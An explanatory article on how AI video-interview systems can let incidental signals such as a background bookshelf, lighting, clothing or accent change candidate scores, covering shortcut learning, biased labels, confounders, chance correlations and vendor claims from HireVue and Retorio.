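# How AI hiring systems judge candidates from background, dress and voice

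## What video hiring systems measure and what counts as an incidental signal

In an automated video interview, candidates record answers to set questions and software scores the recording. Employers use these interviews early in hiring, often to narrow down hundreds or thousands of applicants before a recruiter speaks to any of them. Some products analyse only a transcript of the answers, while others also analyse the candidate's voice or video image. The software may rate a job skill such as problem solving or a personality trait such as extraversion. Most of the debate about these systems concerns the voice and the video image, because both contain a lot of information unrelated to the job.

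If a candidate records the same answer twice, with the same shirt and manner, once in front of a plain wall and once in front of a full bookshelf, a system that scores the transcript receives the same text both times. A system that measures her smile and pitch receives nearly the same numbers, with slight differences because a webcam often sets its exposure from the whole picture and a wall of books dampens echo. A system that processes whole video frames receives very different inputs because most of the pixels around her have changed. Whether the score also changes depends on how developers built and trained the system. When Bavaria's public broadcaster tried this comparison on one commercial product, the bookshelf changed the personality scores.

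An incidental signal is something a system can pick up about a candidate that is neither part of their answer nor needed for the job, such as a bookshelf in the background.

### From recording to ranking

Candidates record themselves on their own laptops or phones, usually at home. In *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews*, Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues point out that a candidate's surroundings might signal personal or protected statuses, and that technical faults might distort the recording. In an office interview, every candidate sits in front of the same wall, and the employer doesn't see anyone's home.

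Next, speech-recognition software turns the audio into text. HireVue, a large American vendor of video interviews, uses a third-party service for this. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* for corporate buyers puts the service's average error rate in English below 10% of words. If only the transcript is passed on for scoring, the bookshelf can no longer affect the result, but an accent still can if the software mishears the speaker and transcribes the wrong words.

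The system then converts the data it has kept into numbers. Numbers from the face might measure the width of a smile or the direction of gaze. Those from the voice measure paraverbal signals, which are how something is said, such as pitch, pace and tone. Those from the whole image can measure almost anything, including colour and brightness. A language model also converts the text of each answer into numbers that represent its meaning in context.

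A trained model turns those numbers into a score. It learns to do this from many past recordings, each labelled with the value it should predict, so the meaning of the score depends on where the labels came from. HireVue (2025) trains one model per competency to predict an expert evaluator's rating of an interview answer. The company reports an average correlation of 0.69 between model scores and expert ratings over 99,411 responses, so the models account for roughly half of the variation in the experts' ratings. Academic systems often use cheaper labels. The IEEE Computer Society describes a design in which crowd workers watched videos, rated the speakers on five personality traits, and rated whether each one deserved an interview invitation. A model using audio, video and text then reached an accuracy of 89.7%. Accuracy in this field generally means closeness to the raters' opinions, which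 nobody has to check against the speakers' actual personalities or job performance.

At the decision stage, HireVue shows recruiters its candidates in tiers and in rank order, and leaves it to the employer to set any pass mark. With a pass mark, a small difference in score can decide whether a candidate advances. In early 2026, researchers at Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested the AI video interview of a recruitment platform, Talenteria, by giving the same scripted answers in 16 sessions. Their report, *Humanless Resources*, gives scores from 4.9 to 6.0 for one post, a legal officer. An employer with a pass mark of 5.5 would have advanced the candidate in at least one session and rejected her in at least one other. Some of the spread may come from glitches, since the synthetic interviewer sometimes stalled or repeated a question. Talenteria says it has since updated its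 models. Even so, anyone testing whether a bookshelf in the background affects scores first needs to know how much scores vary when nothing changes.

### Hand-chosen features, whole frames and prompts

How an incidental signal gets into a score depends heavily on the type of model.

In the oldest type of system, engineers choose what to measure and the model learns only how to weight the measurements. An older HireVue product seems to have worked roughly this way. A legacy help page from the company describes an assessment of about 25,000 data points, including voice tone, facial expressions, eye movements and speech rate. Such a system doesn't measure incidental details such as a bookshelf, so they can affect the score only by interfering with something it does measure. For example, glare on glasses can disrupt eye tracking, and dim light can hide half a smile.

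Developers train deep networks on whole video frames and their labels, without listing which features to use. Training finds whatever patterns in the pixels help predict the labels, so a bookshelf in the background can affect the prediction even if nobody chose it as a feature. Developers can crop each frame to the face, which removes the bookshelf but leaves the glasses, hair and lighting.

The newest type is the multimodal language model, a general-purpose AI model that takes images or sound as well as text. It needs no hiring labels. Someone writes a prompt asking for a rating, such as conscientiousness from one to seven, attaches a few frames or the audio, and gets back a number with a paragraph of reasons. The model's associations with background details such as bookshelves come from its general training, which the employer did not choose and probably cannot inspect. The wording of the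 prompt also affects the rating. Researchers already use language models this way on interview transcripts. In *Mixture of expert large language models* (2026), several models act as human annotators and another combines their ratings. According to Talenteria's website, OpenAI's models do part of its candidate screening and assessment, though Privacy International could not establish how the platform scored spoken answers.

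### Apparent and measured personality

Many of these systems do not go straight from the recording to a hiring score. They infer a personality first, nearly always in terms of the Big Five, the standard five-trait description. Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2018), in *First Impressions*, a survey of the technical literature, define the traits by their opposites:

- Openness: imagination, curiosity and creativity, against shallowness and imperceptiveness.
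- Conscientiousness: organisation, thoroughness and reliability, against carelessness and negligence.
- Extraversion: talkativeness, assertiveness and activity, against silence and reserve.
- Agreeableness: kindness, trust and warmth, against hostility and selfishness.
- Neuroticism: anxiety, moodiness and instability, against emotional stability. Vendors often turn this one round and report "emotional stability" instead.

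Psychologists mostly measure personality traits with questionnaires that ask people to describe themselves. The method has known weaknesses, and job applicants have a reason to flatter themselves, but it is meant to measure how a person habitually thinks and acts. Apparent personality, by contrast, consists of the traits that observers attribute to someone after a brief look. Jacques Junior and colleagues express the difference in two formulas. Behaviour depends on the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), while apparent personality also depends on the observer, A = f(P, S, O). A therefore changes with the observer, even if the candidate does nothing differently.

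The situation also affects ratings. Studies in the same survey found that ratings of one person shift from photograph to photograph, and that photographs of a single face can differ more in rated attractiveness than different people do. Context outside the face can also affect how people read it. In the Kuleshov effect, named after a Soviet film-maker, the emotion viewers see in a neutral face depends on the shot placed next to it. Later attempts to reproduce the effect gave mixed results, though some version of it appears to be real. Observers also influence the ratings. When researchers averaged the hundred faces that raters had scored highest for extraversion in one widely used video collection, the composite smiled and looked female, while the lowest-scoring composite looked male.

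A model's training labels determine which kind of personality it predicts. HireVue's game-based tests, a separate product, learn from candidates who both played the game and took a conventional psychometric test, so their labels are measured traits. Retorio, a company that grew out of the Technical University of Munich, instead trained its video model on other people's ratings. It defends this choice by citing research in which such ratings predicted job performance better than self-descriptions did. The argument has some merit, but the company refers to "peer ratings", and a peer who has shared an office with someone for a year knows things that a stranger cannot learn from a short clip. Further work is needed to show whether the evidence for peers' ratings also applies to strangers' ratings.

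### Brunswik's lens

Psychologists' standard tool for this problem is the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the middle of the twentieth century. A judge cannot observe conscientiousness directly, so they infer it from cues such as a tidy room, a firm voice or a pressed shirt. A cue's validity is how strongly it correlates with the trait, and its utilisation is how strongly the judge relies on it. Tidy bookshelves, for example, could have a correlation of 0.05 with conscientiousness but 0.40 with a judge's ratings of it, which would mean the judge relies heavily on a cue that is almost uninformative. Judges also sometimes overlook cues that would have helped.

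Later researchers turned the picture into an equation. Leaving out a term for anything the listed cues fail to capture, it reads

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighting of the cues would predict the trait, Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies their own weighting, and G is how closely the two weightings agree. If Rₑ, Rₛ and G are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, which are invented but plausible values, accuracy is about 0.17. Replacing the judge with software that applies the same weighting perfectly every time raises Rₛ to 1, but accuracy rises only to 0.24. Vendors are right that consistency is worth having, and HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) emphasizes it, but consistency cannot make the cues more informative or correct a bad weighting. A model that learns from observers' impressions will tend to pick up their weighting, because its training rewards agreement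 with them.

Human judges can rely too heavily on appearance. Olivola and Todorov, as summarised by Jacques Junior and colleagues, found that people who guessed at strangers' characteristics from their looks were generally less accurate than if they had ignored looks altogether. But a visual cue doesn't always affect ratings. In Scott and Roulin's (2024) *Does Background Type and Blurring Affect Performance Ratings in Video Interviews?*, 276 people with hiring experience rated recordings made in a home office, in a bedroom or with a blurred background. The final scores were associated with the quality of the answers but not with the background.

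### What a candidate can change

Incidental signals also differ in how much the candidate can control them. Someone with a spare room can easily change their background, but someone who shares a bedroom may only be able to blur it, if the platform offers that setting. Clothes cost money, and religious dress is rarely optional for those who wear it. Candidates can take off their glasses, but may then be unable to read the questions. Lighting and camera quality depend on equipment, the time of day and the window. An accent takes years to change, if it changes at all, and candidates can't change their faces.

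A cue that candidates can easily adopt for an interview loses whatever information it had once they learn that it counts. A bookshelf, for example, is available as a virtual background. Traits that candidates can't change are harder to fake, but scoring them marks people down for what they are, and these traits often correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

Whether a signal is incidental also depends on the job. Clear spoken English is part of the work in a call centre but irrelevant to a night-shift warehouse picker's job, so the same pronunciation score can measure a skill for one vacancy and an incidental signal for the other.

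### How widely employers use them, and what current products analyse

In a survey of 2,950 job-seekers in five countries by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, about 63% of American respondents had been through an AI interview, up 13% on six months earlier (Burleigh, *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, 2026). Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026) gives 57% for Germany, and HR Grapevine's *Making a bad system worse* (2026) gives 47% for Britain from the same survey. These figures cover AI interviews of all kinds, so they are at best an upper limit on the share of job-seekers who have had a scored video interview.

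Surveys of employers suggest less use of AI than surveys of candidates do. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), from the British body for student employers, found that AI-only selection was still limited and was most notable in game-based tests, at 15%. It also found that 62% of employers expected to use AI in recruitment. The two kinds of survey can be reconciled, because a retailer with 50,000 applicants counts once among employers but up to 50,000 times among candidates. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, from the American association for personnel managers, reports that adoption is strongest in this kind of high-volume hiring, though the interviews are not always on video. One vendor told SHRM that it recommends voice-only phone screens for nurses, machinists and truck drivers, and keeps video for customer-facing or more demanding roles.

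HireVue is the clearest example of what these products analyse. It has hosted more than 40 million video interviews for over 1,100 customers, though AI did not necessarily score all of them. The company announced in January 2021 that it had removed facial analysis from its assessments. It states that its AI-scored interviews use only the transcribed words and ignore face, body language, surroundings, tone and accent. The voice-based AI Interviewer it launched in June 2026 is a partial exception, because its English-proficiency score is based on fluency and pronunciation (HireVue, 2026).

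Other companies still sell tools that draw inferences from face and voice. imentiv offers Big Five personality assessments based on facial expressions and vocal cues in video, though not specifically for hiring. Retorio's position is unclear. Its *AI video interview* page promises to detect "important personality traits" from short application videos. Another Retorio page describes the product as a coaching platform, but Greenhouse's *Retorio*, an entry in a directory of recruiting add-ons, describes an "AI-recruiter" that determines a candidate's fit from personality and communication behaviour.

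No good figure exists for how many employers buy such analysis. The one in circulation comes from HR Tech Feed's *Survey*, an industry news item. According to it, 59% of companies that use AI for interviews assess tone or body language, and 58% collect facial recognition data. Only roughly one in three AI-using companies use it for interviews, so about a fifth of all AI-using companies assess tone or body language this way. "Facial recognition data" may also include simple identity checks, and managers who answer a poll may not know what the software does with the images.

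## Why a signal with no causal link can still change a score

Suppose a candidate puts up a bookshelf the evening before her interview and changes nothing else. For almost any job, the shelf will not make her better at the work, but it may still change her score, because the score depends only on how the software processes the picture. So we cannot assume that a well-built system will ignore a signal with no bearing on the job, or that a signal which changes the score carries information about the job.

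The effect on the score is a simple subtraction:

effect on score = f(video with shelf) − f(video without shelf)

Here f stands for the whole system, from the recording to the final number, and the two videos are identical except for the shelf. The formula doesn't include job performance, so the difference can be large even when the shelf has no effect on the work. It can also be zero for something that matters a great deal. Patience with angry callers is vital in a call centre, but a system that scores three prepared answers may be unable to detect it.

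A feature's effect on the score is also much easier to measure than its effect on job performance, which takes real employees and months of data. A counterfactual test compares the scores of two versions of the same candidate that differ in one feature, so it needs only two videos and access to the system. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to multimodal language models, subtracting the score of the original picture from the score of an edited one. They asked each question 12 times, varying the prompt's ordering and the random seed, because such a model can answer the same question differently each time. They then compared the shares of favourable answers.

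### How training picks up irrelevant features

Training adjusts a model's weights to bring its predictions closer to the labels, without any information about why a feature goes with the labels. If recordings that show books have higher labels on average, giving weight to book-like patterns reduces the error, so training increases that weight.

Researchers sometimes use such signals deliberately. In *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*, Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues (2019) gave their model whole video frames, including the background, because earlier work had found the scene informative. They also added automatic estimates of the speaker's age, facial expression and attractiveness, and got their best results with all of these included. That makes sense given their stated aim of predicting apparent personality.

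A 2017 competition gives a rough idea of how much the scene can add to a model's accuracy. Teams had to predict from 15-second clips whether raters would invite the speaker to a job interview. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winning team's voice model reached an accuracy of 0.900, which rose to 0.906 when the team added features from the whole first frame. Always guessing the average gets about 0.88 on this measure, so the gain is less trivial than it looks. But the frame also included the speaker's face, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from the room.

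Machine-learning researchers call the general problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. Its simplest example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position rather than appearance.

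At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons had fewer because they were smaller). A test on more pictures of the same kind can't show which rule a model learned, because all three pass it. The same problem arises whenever a vendor measures hiring software's accuracy on recordings held back from the training pool. If shelves appear more often in training recordings with high labels, the same is usually true of the held-back ones, so a model that relies on shelves will look more accurate.

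Image backgrounds were among the first shortcuts that researchers measured carefully. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs into nine classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, and removed the objects. Models trained on the remaining backgrounds still named the right class about 40% to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Standard models also lost 6 to 22 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers moved objects from a background typical of their class to a random one. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background could make a model name the background's class instead of the object's. A model trained on randomly paired objects and backgrounds was only about 15% accurate on backgrounds alone, which is good evidence that the reliance on backgrounds came from correlations in the training data.

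The same work found that more accurate models coped better with changed backgrounds, but the problem persists. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on images of objects pasted onto progressively less related backgrounds. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. They also looked inside one model and found errors in which many patches of the image pointed to the right object, but the model failed to combine that evidence properly.

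These experiments concern objects, which have a correct name, and the size of the effect may not carry over to judgements of people. Bersch and colleagues found that natural scenes caused most of the loss in accuracy, while in human environments accuracy more often rose as the mismatch grew. Interview backgrounds are nearly all human environments. The experiments show that vision models use backgrounds, but not how much a bookshelf would change a candidate's score.

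### When the labels already favour the shelf

The most direct way for a shelf to enter a score is through the people who supply the labels. Suppose their ratings follow this rule:

rater score = 50 + 10 × answer quality + 6 × shelf

Answer quality is 0 for an average answer and 1 for an answer one standard deviation better. Shelf is 1 if a bookshelf is visible and 0 otherwise. The two are unrelated, so candidates with a visible bookshelf give answers that are, on average, as good as those of candidates without one.

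If half the candidates have a shelf, a model that uses only answer quality does best by predicting 53 + 10 × answer quality. Its predictions are 3 points too low for candidates with a shelf and 3 points too high for those without. A model that can detect shelves will learn to predict 50 + 10 × answer quality and add 6 points for a shelf, because that removes the error completely.

A candidate with an answer quality of 0.5 now gets 55 without a shelf and 61 with one. If the employer's cut-off is 60, she advances only if she has a shelf. To pass, she would need an answer quality of 1.0 without a shelf but only 0.4 with one. If answer quality follows a bell curve, about 16% of candidates without a shelf will pass, compared with about 34% of those with one.

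The model that uses shelves would look better on the usual accuracy figures, because it explains all of the variation in the raters' scores, while the model that ignores them explains about 92%. But it is a worse measure of answer quality. Its correlation with quality is about 0.96, compared with 1 for the model that ignores shelves.

It is less clear whether real raters give anything like 6 points for a shelf. In *Virtual first impressions*, Cook, Thompson and Ross (2023) showed 167 people photographs of faces on six video-call backgrounds and asked them to rate each person's competence from 1 to 7. Faces averaged 4.96 in front of a bookcase and 4.41 in front of a living room. But they averaged 4.85 in front of a blank wall, which was not significantly different from the bookcase in statistical terms. The raters seem to have marked people down for the living room more than they rewarded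 them for the books. Smiling made a bigger difference than switching from the living room to the bookcase, with happy faces averaging 5.06 and neutral ones 4.31.

Studies of complete interviews, including Scott and Roulin's, have mostly found no effect of the background. Roulin and colleagues studied 626 mock interviews rated by professional hiring managers and 523 interviews with real applicants to competitive education programmes. Backgrounds that signalled a personal or protected status were very rare in both sets and were unrelated to the ratings. Cook and colleagues suggest that differences in voice or gesture may have masked the background's effect in earlier video studies, so they used still photographs. Photographs isolate the background, but they leave raters with very little else to judge, whereas raters who hear a candidate's answers have better evidence than the background.

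So the danger depends on who produces the labels and how. Trained raters who hear full answers may pass on little or no preference for shelves. Many academic models, however, learned from the ratings of crowd workers who watched short clips of strangers, which is closer to the conditions in Cook's experiment. *AVI-Personality* (2026) criticises such datasets because the clips come from sources such as YouTube, have nothing to do with interviews, and were rated by untrained annotators. It offers a replacement dataset of structured interview answers, with interview performance rated by recruiters.

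There is better evidence that models learn raters' preferences when the labels contain them. In the data for the 2017 competition, raters gave above-average ratings for being invited to an interview to 56% of women and just under 50% of men, and to 54% of white speakers and 44% of Black speakers. They also favoured younger women and older men. Escalante and colleagues found nearly the same age pattern in the winning system's predictions for men over 25, and a similar one for women, with the peak at a slightly later age. Geirhos and colleagues cite a better-known case, a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions and favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the names of all-women colleges still revealed gender.

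### When something else influences both the shelf and the outcome

An employer could get better labels by replacing raters' scores with managers' later judgements of the people it hired. But a shelf in the candidate's background could still predict those judgements, even if the managers never saw the interviews and so could not have been influenced by it. This can happen if there is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the presence of the shelf and the managers' judgements.

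In a simplified example, an employer hires all 1,000 of its candidates, 40% of whom are well-off. A shelf is visible behind 70% of the well-off candidates and 30% of the others. Managers rate 60% of the well-off candidates and 40% of the others as good hires, perhaps because the well-off could afford training or unpaid internships.

| | Shelf visible | No shelf visible |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off (400) | 280, including 168 good hires | 120, including 72 good hires |
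| Others (600) | 180, including 72 good hires | 420, including 168 good hires |
| Everyone (1,000) | 460, including 240 good hires | 540, including 240 good hires |

Among candidates with a shelf, 240 out of 460 are good hires, or 52%. Among those without, 240 out of 540 are, or 44%. A model whose only input is whether there is a shelf will therefore rate candidates with one nearly 8 percentage points higher than those without.

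But the shelf doesn't affect how well anyone works. With or without a shelf, well-off candidates are good hires 60% of the time and the others 40% of the time. If the model had information about wealth, using the shelf wouldn't reduce its error any further. Employers don't usually collect that information, so the model uses the shelf as a proxy for it.

If everyone starts using a virtual bookshelf, 48% of candidates with a visible shelf will be good hires, the same as the overall rate. The model will keep adding 8 points for a visible shelf until someone retrains it.

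Geirhos and colleagues describe a very similar case in medicine. A system detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The hospital influenced both the token and the rate of disease, much as wealth influences both the shelf and the managers' ratings.

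Wealth is only one possible confounder. If conscientious people both kept more books and did better work, the table could look the same with "conscientious" in place of "well-off". Adding a shelf would still not improve anyone's performance, but the shelf would be a sign of a trait the employer wants. The employer can't tell from the 52% and 44% which explanation is true, and would need data on wealth and conscientiousness themselves to find out.

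### When the match is a coincidence

A feature unrelated to job performance will sometimes correlate with it by chance. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 irrelevant yes/no features, such as whether there is a lamp on the left or a blue object in the frame, against later job performance, and keeps any that pass a 5% significance test. Each irrelevant feature has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, so about 50 will pass and look predictive.

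Statisticians have standard corrections for this. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) used two of them to audit personality software in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 features would have to pass at 0.005%. This keeps the chance that even one irrelevant feature gets through to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the threshold down the list, which limits the share of false findings among those the developer keeps.

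Training a neural network involves no such tests, and so no such corrections. A coincidence in the training data lowers the training error just as a real relationship does. How much this matters depends on the amount of data. With 200 past hires, an irrelevant feature passes the 5% test if its correlation with performance reaches about 0.14, and the most strongly correlated of 1,000 irrelevant features will typically reach about 0.24. With 20,000 hires, those figures fall to about 0.014 and 0.024. Chance correlations therefore shrink as the data grow, but the effects of biased labels and confounders don't. Chance is a serious risk for a custom model trained on an employer's last 200 hires, but a small one for a model trained on millions of rated answers.

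The usual safeguard is to test the model on people it was not trained on. Of the 50 lucky features, only two or three would pass a second test on new candidates, and about half of those would point in the opposite direction. This safeguard requires that the test candidates don't also appear in the training data. In the First Impressions dataset of YouTube clips, which the 2017 competition used, Escalante and colleagues found that 84% of the test clips came from a video that had also supplied at least one training clip. The clips show different moments, and the camera angle can change, but they normally show the same person and often the same room. If a model has memorised that a certain poster goes with a high rating, that memory may raise its test score and be mistaken for skill.

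### When the room disturbs the measurement

Background and lighting can also change a score even if the model has learned nothing about them. Suppose a system rates the strength of a candidate's smile from 0 to 1 and multiplies the rating by 10 to get her score. In good light, the software rates her smile at 0.7, so she gets 7 points. In poor light, it fails to detect the corners of her mouth and rates the same smile at 0.4, so she gets 4. Her score drops by 3 points even though the model has no weight for lighting.

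Correcting the labels or finding every confounder would not help here. Even if smiling perfectly predicted job success, the score would still be wrong because the system measured smiling incorrectly.

Removing the background from a video can introduce a new error. One team in the 2017 competition wanted to measure how much each speaker moved. An earlier method had used the whole frame, so when someone filmed in a public place or on the road, the movement behind them swamped the measurement. The team therefore cropped each video to the face, which removed most of the background, but the face detector occasionally picked out a face on a poster or a music cover instead of the speaker. Escalante and colleagues note that these mistakes were easy to catch because a face on a poster never moves. It is harder to notice when a detector is slightly less accurate in dim light.

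Roulin and colleagues found that problems with recording quality were rare and only modestly related to ratings. But their raters were people, who can see that a picture is dim and make allowances. Software can do so only if its developers have built in a quality check or trained it on enough badly lit recordings.

### When the association comes from pre-training

Multimodal language models don't need hiring labels, but they retain associations from pre-training, when they learn from huge numbers of images and texts.

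*SAGE* (2025) explains one way this happens in models that learn to match pictures with descriptions. A photograph of a land bird usually shows land behind it, but the description may say only "a photo of a landbird". Because the text doesn't mention the background, the model comes to associate land with the word "landbird". It may then choose the wrong description for a water bird standing on land. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies the same kind of pairing as an important reason why larger models report an object that is missing from a picture but whose usual background is present.

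A bookshelf could acquire a meaning in this way. Photographs of professors and lawyers often have books in them, though their captions rarely mention the books. If a model links shelves to professors, and has learned from text to link professors to diligence, a shelf may affect how it rates someone's conscientiousness. This example is a guess, but researchers have found associations of the same general type.

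*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for associations between words and visual features by ranking a large set of pictures by how well they match a word, then checking which features are more common among the top matches than in the whole set. When face photographs were ranked by their match with "good", one model put a disproportionate number of smiling faces at the top. With the word "person", smiling faces were 12 percentage points more common among the same model's top matches than in the whole set, and people wearing ties were 6 points more common. Of 15 associations that could be checked in a second set of photographs, 14 went in the same direction, so most of them come from the models rather than from one set of pictures.

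The associations also differ from model to model. For the word "person", another of the models ranked smiling faces lower than their share of the images would suggest in the first set, and higher in the second. An employer whose vendor switches to a new underlying model may therefore get different preferences even if the prompt stays the same. All these results come from models that match images to text. Many multimodal systems are built on such models, but an association in the underlying model may not affect the finished system's written ratings. Only a counterfactual test on the finished system can show whether it does.

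### What a trait name hides

In systems that infer a personality first, the shelf reaches the hiring score through a trait. Suppose a system rates conscientiousness like this:

conscientiousness = 3 + 1 × organised answer + 0.5 × shelf + 0.5 × ironed shirt

A candidate who gives an organised answer in a crumpled shirt, with no shelf behind her, gets the same conscientiousness rating as one who gives a disorganised answer in an ironed shirt in front of a shelf. The recruiter sees "conscientiousness: 4" for both. Examining the hiring formula won't reveal the shelf's effect either, because only the 4 goes into the hiring score. The formula will show that candidates rated as conscientious do better, which sounds reasonable.

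An explanation of a decision may not show whether the room affected it. The winning system in the 2017 competition produced a short text for each decision, saying for instance that a woman would get an interview because she appeared high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism. The text also named the channel, such as the face or the voice, that had contributed most to each impression. The judges gave these explanations 4.31 out of 5 for clarity. But the system had merged the voice features with the whole-frame features before its final stage, so that stage could not separate the effect of the speaker's voice from that of the room she was sitting in.

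A strong link between a trait and a hiring recommendation can also reflect how the ratings were collected. In the competition data, ratings of the five traits accounted for about 91% of the variation in the interview ratings, but the same crowd workers had supplied both, on the same form, straight after watching the same two clips. Anything that made a speaker look organised to them, including her surroundings, could also have made them want to invite her to an interview, so the 91% mainly shows that the raters were consistent with themselves.

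Rhea and colleagues showed that a trait score can change for reasons a recruiter would not connect with the trait. Between November 2020 and September 2021 they tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from résumés and online profiles, using material from 94 graduate students. Neither test involved video. Humantic AI's extraversion scores for résumés with and without a LinkedIn address had a correlation of only 0.08. The two runs were about four months apart, and the software appeared to pull in information from the LinkedIn profile, so the address itself was not the only difference.

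Crystal's scores changed with the résumé's file format. For two people, the "steadiness" score rose from around 30 with a plain-text résumé to around 60 with a PDF. For two others, the plain-text version scored about twice as high as the PDF. The word "steadiness" gives an employer no reason to suspect that file format affects the score. Checking the averages would not have revealed the problem either, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out, and the median steadiness score stayed at 22 or 23 in every run.

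## The case for using any signal that predicts

Suppose the employer with 1,000 candidates has 300 jobs to fill and knows only who has a bookshelf behind them. Of the candidates with a visible shelf, 52% would be good hires, against 44% of the others. If the employer picks 300 people at random, it can expect 144 good hires. Picking only from the candidates with a shelf raises that to about 157, a gain of about 13, even though the shelf doesn't make anyone better at the work.

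The case for using incidental signals is that employers have to choose between strangers with very little information, and will get many decisions wrong whatever they do. Anything that correlates with later performance reduces the errors a little. On this view, an employer needs to know that a signal predicts performance, but not why.

### Prediction without an explanation

The position makes sense only if the correlation holds for candidates whose data wasn't used to train the model, and preferably for those who applied later. This condition rules out most coincidences, along with cues that candidates have learned to fake.

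Employers already rely on signals they can't explain. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of business-school rankings. A school's rank explains little of the variation in graduates' careers, but employers use it because few other facts about an applicant predict better. They don't usually ask whether the school taught its students to do the job well or just admitted people who would have done well anyway.

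The case also rests on a comparison with human interviewers, who may react differently to the same shirt or bookshelf from one day to the next. ECONtribute's *How objective are job interviews?* (2024) summarises an analysis by Jonas Radbruch and Amelie Schiprowski of high-stakes admission and hiring interviews, which found that the previous interview strongly influenced how interviewers assessed the next candidate. Software that scores each recording separately doesn't have this problem. An employer can also run a counterfactual test on software much more easily than on a hiring manager. If the test shows that a bookshelf adds half a point, the employer can decide whether to keep using that signal.

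### Retorio's defence

Retorio, the Munich company that trained its video model on other people's ratings, has used part of this argument. Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested its software with several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. According to the broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the software attributed completely different traits to the same person depending on the background. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* quotes the company's reply: "Just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account".

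The reply has some force because Retorio openly says its product measures how people come across. If observers think people with books look conscientious, an accurate model of observers should give those people higher scores. But this justifies the software only by what interviewers already do. In Brunswik's lens model, Retorio is describing how heavily judges use a cue, while an employer who wants good employees needs to know the cue's validity, meaning how well it predicts who will be a good employee.

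Retorio's templates for its customers also make two promises that are hard to keep at the same time. *Template interal Employees* tells staff that the software lets their company see applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters". *Template external applicant* compares the software to a colleague "who is not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". A model that learns thousands of recruiters' impressions will tend to learn their prejudices too, unless its developers find and remove them.

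Retorio's *Video recruitment done right* promises that the results include only factors within the applicant's control. This is a reasonable limit, which allows the system to consider a bookshelf in the background but not the applicant's skin colour.

The rule conflicts with the demand for lasting predictions, though, because it favours the cues that are easiest to fake. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that personality scores taken from faces may have the advantage of being harder to manipulate than questionnaires, which applicants can answer to please the employer.

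Retorio's co-founder, Christoph Hohenberger, has also argued that the scores don't determine hiring decisions by themselves. "We are an assisting tool," he told Schellmann in *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*. One of his customers, Mark Gray, told her that he treats the score as one data point among many and invites most candidates to record an interview, whatever he thought of them on the first call. Using the software this way reduces the harm from misleading cues, but it also reduces the benefit from useful ones, which weakens the reason for buying the software.

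### The Photo Big 5 study

The largest study to support the position, by Guenzel and colleagues, used photographs rather than video interviews. They started with 235,930 people who had earned an MBA from one of 110 leading American schools between 2000 and 2023 and had started a job soon afterwards. Of these, 146,326 had a LinkedIn profile photo. A neural network turned each usable photo into five personality scores, which the researchers call the Photo Big 5. They kept the 96,909 people with scores whose first job was in the United States, 70,593 men and 26,316 women.

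The researchers then worked out, separately for men and women, which mix of the five scores went with the highest pay in the first job after the degree. A "desirable" personality in this study means only that mix. They ranked people by how closely they matched it and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. They did the same for other outcomes, with these results in the 2025 draft:

| Top fifth compared with bottom fifth | Men | Women |
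|---|---|---|
| First-job pay, allowing only for graduation year | 8.4% higher | 11.8% higher |
| The same, also allowing for race, age, attractiveness, features of the photo, and school | 4.3% higher | 4.7% higher |
| The same, also allowing for occupation | 2.8% higher | 4.2% higher |
| Growth in pay over the next five years | 2.2% more | 2.4% more |
| Time spent at the first employer | 20% longer | 37% longer |

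The photo features included blur, glasses, facial expression and signs of digital editing. For scale, the researchers compare the 4.3% and 4.7% with the pay gap between white and Black graduates, which was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women after the same adjustments. They also found that the photo scores correlated little with grades or admission-test results, so an employer could learn something from the scores that isn't in a transcript.

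The same trait could predict a better result on one measure and a worse result on another. Extraversion went with higher pay but a lower-ranked business school. For women, conscientiousness went with higher starting pay but slower growth afterwards. In a newer version of the paper, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) report that people tend to enter occupations that value their traits, and that they earn more when their traits match the demands of the occupation. An employer would therefore have to find out which scores predict success in each job, rather than look for one "good" personality.

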